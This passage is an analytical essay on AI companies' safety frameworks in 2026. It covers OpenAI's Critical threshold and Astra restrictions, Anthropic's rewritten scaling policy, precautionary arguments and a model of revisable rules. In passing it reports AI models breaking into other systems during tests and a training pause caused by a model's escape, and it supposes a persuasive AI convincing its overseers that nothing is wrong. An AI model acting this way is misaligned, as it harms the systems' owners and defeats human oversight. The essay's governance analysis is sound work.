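Of the steps credited to the framework, the two-week pause has the weakest link to it, though people credit it most often. When OpenAI introduced the pause in August, it cited both developments. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. Condon dates the first halt to July, before OpenAI had its doubts about Astra. If that is right, the threshold cannot have started the pause, though it may have affected what OpenAI required before resuming.

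The threshold much more plausibly explains the restrictions on Astra itself. OpenAI tied them to the finding of 6 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework also gave staff a name for their finding and a reason to disclose it within a day. A company with no such threshold could have kept the test results to itself until release.

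Even so, the incident probably made the response stronger. Employees who had just watched two models break into another company had little reason to doubt that a more capable one was dangerous. A better test of the commitments would be a company reaching its highest threshold with no recent failure to explain to lawmakers.

### Anthropic after its rewrite

Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with risk reports and public goals in February, so none of its remaining rules required a pause like OpenAI's. In August it told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The claim was bold, given that Anthropic had disclosed a few weeks earlier that Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. 北京商报 later reported that Anthropic had responded to those incidents by moving about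 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the Critical rating was its early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR thought the company's models might already have crossed it by mid-July, less than five months after Anthropic dropped the old promise. If they had, Anthropic dropped the promise much closer to the deadline than Karnofsky's "within about two years" had suggested. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so it is not certain that the old promise would have come due.

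On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards legislation he wants, which would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also slow development at the frontier and limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, perhaps with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

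This is evidence that a company can act cautiously after loosening its commitments. But pausing general releases does little about the risk METR was assessing, because models speed up AI research inside the company that builds them whether or not customers can use them. A release pause mainly reduces misuse by outsiders and gives safety teams more time. The proposed wait would address the research risk more directly, since it applies before release.

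The pause is also easier to reverse than a commitment with a published trigger. OpenAI had to explain Astra using a published definition, which critics could compare with the evidence. If Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will have less to judge that decision against, because the company had not said in its policy when such a pause would begin or end.

### Did Karnofsky's forecast hold?

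Karnofsky had forecast that no frontier company would slow significantly on its own because of its safety policy. By December, two had slowed in some way, but whether this contradicts the forecast depends partly on why they slowed.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra come closest to refuting Karnofsky's claim. The company acted before any rival did, and it cited its framework. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". But less than four weeks passed between the first doubt and the decision that Astra was fit for release, and some training continued throughout, so Karnofsky could reasonably say that this was not a significant slowdown. The September pause covered much more of OpenAI's work, and the company abandoned the training run involved, according to the Chinese account, but an escape caused that pause. Anthropic's November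 pause was also substantial, but it covered releases and did not follow from a threshold in the company's policy.

The forecast therefore holds if read narrowly, with the Astra restrictions as a small exception. But if read as a prediction that commercial pressure would prevent any voluntary slowdown, it had proved wrong by the end of September. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had warned in August that the same pressure might soon end OpenAI's pause. OpenAI did resume within weeks, then stopped again for another reason.

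The forecast is also a poor measure of whether commitments are useful. A well-prepared company should need only a short delay, because it will have most of the safeguards ready when its models reach the threshold. A long pause would more often mean that the company had prepared badly or that no company could have built the safeguards. Karnofsky was mainly worried about the second possibility. OpenAI's experience is not evidence about it, because OpenAI itself decided what safeguards Critical required and found that it could provide them.

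### What two companies can show

OpenAI set an admittedly speculative threshold when its models were nowhere near the danger, and amended the text once. The threshold still prompted early disclosure and stricter controls, which counts against the claim that commitments written in 2023 were bound to be useless or harmful by the time they applied.

The events of summer 2026 do not show whether OpenAI would have kept a more demanding commitment. Anthropic's old policy implied protection against state-backed hackers, which its own staff thought would take years. OpenAI's text implied only that it would halt until it had written a standard. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to meet a specific security level that it could not reach by August 2026, it might have paused for much longer, amended the promise in July, or found that Astra fell just short of Critical.

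Anthropic's conduct also can't show that its old promise would have failed, because the company removed the promise before anyone could test it. Its caution in November could mean that the promise was unnecessary, or that the year's incidents and public pressure had the effect the promise would have had. The heads of both companies had called for a slowdown by late September, so neither company was acting in the competitive climate that Anthropic described in February.

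A harder test may come from another part of OpenAI's 2025 framework. The company also rates a model Critical if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI's would trigger much later. As with cyberattacks, the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, but it does not yet say what those would be. Testers could check Astra by letting it attack software, but they have no comparable way to test for runaway research. OpenAI would also lose far more by holding back a model that speeds up all of its work.

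## Does uncertainty call for stricter commitments instead?

Karnofsky argues that companies should be free to correct their frameworks because the drafters of 2023 couldn't know where danger began. Many critics agree that the drafters didn't know this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a company shouldn't take more risk just because it might be overestimating the danger. If it doesn't know where danger starts, it should set its thresholds well below its best guess, and later change them only to make them stricter.

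This precautionary reply holds only if it is much worse for a company to be too lax than too strict. A company that is too strict loses time and money but can relax its commitments later. If it is too lax, people may die, or someone may gain a dangerous ability that nobody can take away. On this view, a company should accept being needlessly strict many times to avoid being dangerously lax once.

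### The precautionary principle

The idea comes from environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This wording only stops people from using doubt as an excuse for delay. Stricter versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Anthropic's 2024 rule was similarly strict, because it counted uncertainty against the company.

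In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a precautionary case against OpenAI's 2025 revision. He called the new rules for releasing dangerous models "a rather large retreat", although he thought they changed little in practice, and he welcomed the stronger thresholds for biological weapons. He objected more deeply to how OpenAI chose which risks to track. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The 2023 framework also had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified. Without it, OpenAI must notice a new danger before adding it to the framework. Mowshowitz wants a company to treat a model as High whenever the company suspects the capability, even if nobody can measure it well.

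Other developers have the same gap. Most of those assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. This limits how well living documents can remedy ignorance, because a company can revise its policy only in response to dangers that somebody has looked for.

Slow detection is another reason for wide margins. One of OpenAI's triggers for runaway research requires several months of sped-up progress, with a new generation of models perhaps every four weeks. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have gone through at least three generations before it could confirm the pace. If the safeguards then took two months to build, two more generations would arrive before they were ready. He acknowledges that this trigger is a backstop to an earlier one, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, but he considers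 that threshold far too high as well.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the precautionary reply its best theoretical support in a 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when development can't be undone but preserving the land leaves the option to develop it later. If people will learn more about the land's value, waiting has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

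Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice, since the developer can never recall them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing is worth 10 a year for five years, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and publishing it does harm of 200. Publishing now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 on average, which beats never publishing. If the developer instead waits a year, and its tests then show whether the model is dangerous, it gives up the first year's 10 but publishes only if the model is safe. That is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 on average, so waiting is better even though publishing now beats never publishing.

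The advantage of waiting disappears if the tests are inconclusive. The company then faces the same gamble with a year less to benefit, so the gamble is worth 40 − 20 = 20. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have at least a 62.5% chance of giving an answer. Karnofsky expects the zone of ambiguity to last, and even the large laboratory trial in biology did not end it. The argument for waiting is strongest when a good test is coming. Otherwise, the case for strictness has to depend on the size of the possible harm. If the harm in the example were 600, publishing without evidence would be a bad bet however long the company had waited.

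A company can also undo many decisions to loosen its safeguards. It can switch a classifier back on within hours, though it can't withdraw an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon. The safety margin should therefore be widest for acts that can't be undone, such as publishing weights or leaving them open to theft. Mowshowitz argues that harm from persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework, is harder to reverse than it looks, because a very persuasive AI could convince the people who would have to stop it that nothing was wrong.

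Promises can be hard to restore once weakened. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like its Risk Reports. If they do, restoring Anthropic's old text would not by itself reverse those changes.

### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, notably in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that the strong version is paralysing because every course of action carries risks, including the precaution, so the principle forbids them all. Restricting nuclear power can mean burning more fossil fuel. Slow drug approval protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. In his view, people find the principle useful only because they ignore some of the risks.

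Strict AI commitments also carry risks. A classifier that blocks help with weapons may also block a virologist working on a vaccine. Karnofsky's worry about neglected ordinary security is another example, as is Anthropic's argument that a pause would let less careful developers set the pace. Falling behind could also be irreversible, and if so, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would give a company some reason to keep competing. This argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of a few weeks.

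Sunstein still supports narrower precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm, provided that people also weigh the downsides of the precautions. His objection therefore rules out strictness that ignores those downsides, but it allows a wide margin when erring in one direction would be much worse than erring in the other.

People also disagree about how much a moderate improvement in safety matters. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given amount of commercial pain, and he values small gains. He rejects the view that companies will either adopt far better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face almost certain disaster. Someone who holds that view will see little value in better classifiers or security, and will want commitments strict enough to stop a company. In Karnofsky's view, many small gains could be lost if a commitment provokes a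 backlash.

Finally, strictness may damage a company's credibility if the company repeatedly raises alarms that come to nothing. So far there is little sign of a large loss of credibility in AI, but loosening a commitment has visibly damaged trust. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was fine with what Karnofsky had published, which included an escape clause in case rivals did not hold back. But the commenter was unhappy that Anthropic employees had not mentioned this condition when discussing the commitment in conversations.

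### An illustrative model

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. A company can either keep a strict safety rule or let someone revise it. The danger the rule guards against is real with probability *s*, and if it is, going without the safeguards does harm *H*. If it isn't, needless strictness does harm *K*, which can include lost credibility.

| | The danger is real | The danger isn't real |
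|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | Harm *H* if the company flouts it (chance *v*) | Cost *K* if the company obeys it (chance 1 − *v*) |
| Let someone revise it | Harm *H* if the reviser wrongly loosens it (chance *e*) | Cost *K* if the reviser wrongly stays strict (chance *w*) |

Keeping the rule costs *s*·*v*·*H* + (1 − *s*)·(1 − *v*)·*K* on average, and revising it costs *s*·*e*·*H* + (1 − *s*)·*w*·*K*. Revising is therefore better when

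*s* × *H* × (*e* − *v*) < (1 − *s*) × *K* × (1 − *v* − *w*)

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the danger is real one time in ten (*s* = 0.1), needless strictness causes a loss of 10, and the reviser wrongly stays strict one time in five (*w* = 0.2). The table gives the level of harm below which revising is better.

| How often the company flouts a kept rule | Reviser wrongly loosens half the time (*e* = 0.5) | Reviser wrongly loosens one time in five (*e* = 0.2) |
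|---|---|---|
| Never (*v* = 0) | 144 | 360 |
| *v* = 0.2 | 180 | Any harm |
| *v* = 0.4 | 360 | Any harm |
| *v* = 0.5 | Any harm | Any harm |

If the company always obeys its rules and the reviser is right only half the time when the danger is real, revising is better only if the harm from the danger is less than about 14 times the loss from needless strictness. Catastrophes are much worse than that, so the precautionary reply is right by a wide margin in this case. But if the company would break the rule half the time anyway, revising is better however large the harm, because the rule prevents no more harm than the reviser does and causes more needless strictness when the danger isn't real.

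For very large harms, the choice between strict and revisable commitments depends mostly on whether the company is more likely to wrongly loosen a good rule or to flout it. With a harm of 10,000 and a company that flouts its rules one time in five, revising is better only if the company wrongly loosens good rules less than about 20.5% of the time. Doubling the loss from false alarms to 20 would raise that figure only to about 21%. So for catastrophic risks, arguments about the losses from false alarms and about credibility matter much less than arguments about honesty.

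The same people often decide both whether to break a rule and whether to rewrite it, so a company that is more likely to break its rules is probably also more likely to rewrite them badly. A defender of revision therefore can't assume that a company that would break its rules under pressure would revise them wisely. The company may even be more likely to loosen a rule wrongly than to break it, because breaking a published commitment is embarrassing and may be illegal in California, while rewriting one is legal and can look responsible. Revision has the advantage only if something, such as outsiders examining the reasons, makes it more honest than quiet rule-breaking. It is at least done openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz strongly criticised Anthropic's rewrite but thought that officially giving up a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

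The model also assumes that a company breaks a rule equally often whether or not the danger is real. If staff can tell the difference to some extent, and break the rule 60% of the time when it is pointless but only 20% when it matters, then with *e* = 0.5 revising is better only for harms below 60. The threshold is 360 if they break it 40% of the time in both cases. Informal rule-breaking would serve the same purpose as revision, by relaxing the rule mostly when it is pointless. The railway evidence suggests that such selective rule-breaking doesn't last, because shortcuts become habits.

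The model also favours the precautionary side by assuming that wrongly loosening a rule always leads to harm. In practice, a company may be careful without a rule. Anthropic, for example, paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

Some critics think that neither option offers much protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote after Anthropic rewrote its policy that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the faintest belief in it. A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance, which is a fair test of a prediction. If he is right that companies always flout or loosen a rule when it matters, strict and flexible rules lead to the same expected harm, and only enforcement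 by someone outside the company would reduce it.

### Have revisions tightened or loosened?

Zhu's count is still the best available evidence on how companies revise their frameworks. In it, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, though the developers differ a good deal.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Changes to existing commitments | Of which loosened | New commitments |
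|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 (88%) | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 (59%) | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 (65%) | 22 |
| Total | 12 | 306 | 230 (75%) | 173 |

"Loosened" here covers commitments that companies weakened, removed or moved to another document. No single company is responsible for the pattern, as Zhu found that the loosened share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. The share was 78% in revisions made before California's law took effect and 72% in those made since.

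Some of the loosened commitments are easy to understand. Meta's old policy ruled out releasing a High-risk model externally. Its new one allows release if there is strong additional evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. xAI replaced its numerical limit on how often its models could lie on MASK, a test of honesty, with a general criterion. Microsoft used to discuss every six months how its framework might need improving, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It said it was aligning the timetable with its regulatory obligations, so a legal minimum seems to have led it to promise less.

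The count depends on how Zhu coded the changes. Zhu coded a change as a weakening even if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Without these 54 mixed changes, the share falls to 70%. Every change also has equal weight, whether it drops a promise to pause or narrows a monitoring duty.

New commitments have the largest effect on the balance between tightenings and loosenings. If each one counts as a tightening, tightenings outnumber loosenings by 249 to 230. But a third of the new commitments come from Meta's single revision, and without Meta, loosenings lead by 219 to 179. Adding a duty to publish a report also doesn't necessarily make up for removing a duty to stop.

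Companies left roughly 43% of the commitments unchanged from one version to the next, loosened about the same share, and tightened about 14%.

The model depends on how often companies loosen a rule when the danger is real, which can't be worked out from the tally. With the invented numbers above, a company that never loosened a rule when the danger was real would still loosen 72% of its rules, because most of the dangers aren't real. A company that always loosened a rule when the danger was real would loosen 82%. The two totals are similar whenever real dangers are rare.

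Companies identify strengthenings more clearly than weakenings, but this is only weak evidence. The difference nearly disappears if Zhu's count includes only the changes that an account omits entirely, which are 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Much of the problem is that companies name the kind of commitment that changed without saying whether it became stronger or weaker.

A better method would be to track each loosened commitment until the danger it covered either occurred or turned out not to be real. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to drop its clause about how a Critical model behaves would probably count as a mistake, and Anthropic's decision to drop its autonomy trigger as a sound correction.

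### A rule that revisions can only tighten

If outsiders can't tell whether a company loosened its safety framework for honest or self-serving reasons, the company could promise never to loosen it. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than a promise to revise wisely, because they would need to judge only whether a change loosens the framework, not why the company made it. Executives facing a launch would also have nothing to gain from finding fault with the existing framework.

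A complete ban on loosening would risk repeating the problem with British Rail's rule book, which came to forbid what the job required. It would also discourage ambitious first drafts, as Karnofsky's regrets about 2023 suggest. And many revisions are not simply looser or stricter. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite dropped both its Medium ceiling on releases and its flawed test of safeguards. A ban on loosening might have kept the ceiling, but it could also have kept the flawed test, which a company could defend as an extra requirement.

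A narrower ban would cover only safeguards that already work. Anthropic has adopted something close to this for its ASL-3 protections. The details may change, but the company promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Anthropic has already built these safeguards, so the objection that nobody can build them doesn't apply. The minimum also leaves room for correction, since Anthropic could loosen Claude Fable 5's biology blocks in August without breaking the promise, as long as the classifiers stayed above that minimum. However, Anthropic itself judges whether a new measure is as robust as the old one.

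Anthropic has made another promise that works in one direction. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, and it could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this clause, because it lets one company's improvement raise the standard for the rest.

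Neither promise helps much with dangers for which nobody has yet built a safeguard, which are the ones that most worry precautionary critics. For these dangers, a company could allow loosening but demand much more evidence for it than for tightening. In the model, suppose this cuts the chance of wrongly loosening from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of wrongly staying strict from 0.2 to 0.5. The change lowers the average loss whenever the harm is more than nine times the loss from needless strictness. With a harm of 1,000, the average loss from revising falls from 51.8 to 24.5. A strict rule that the company always obeyed would have an average loss of only 9. If the company broke the rule one time in five, the average loss would be 27.2, slightly more than under cautious revising.
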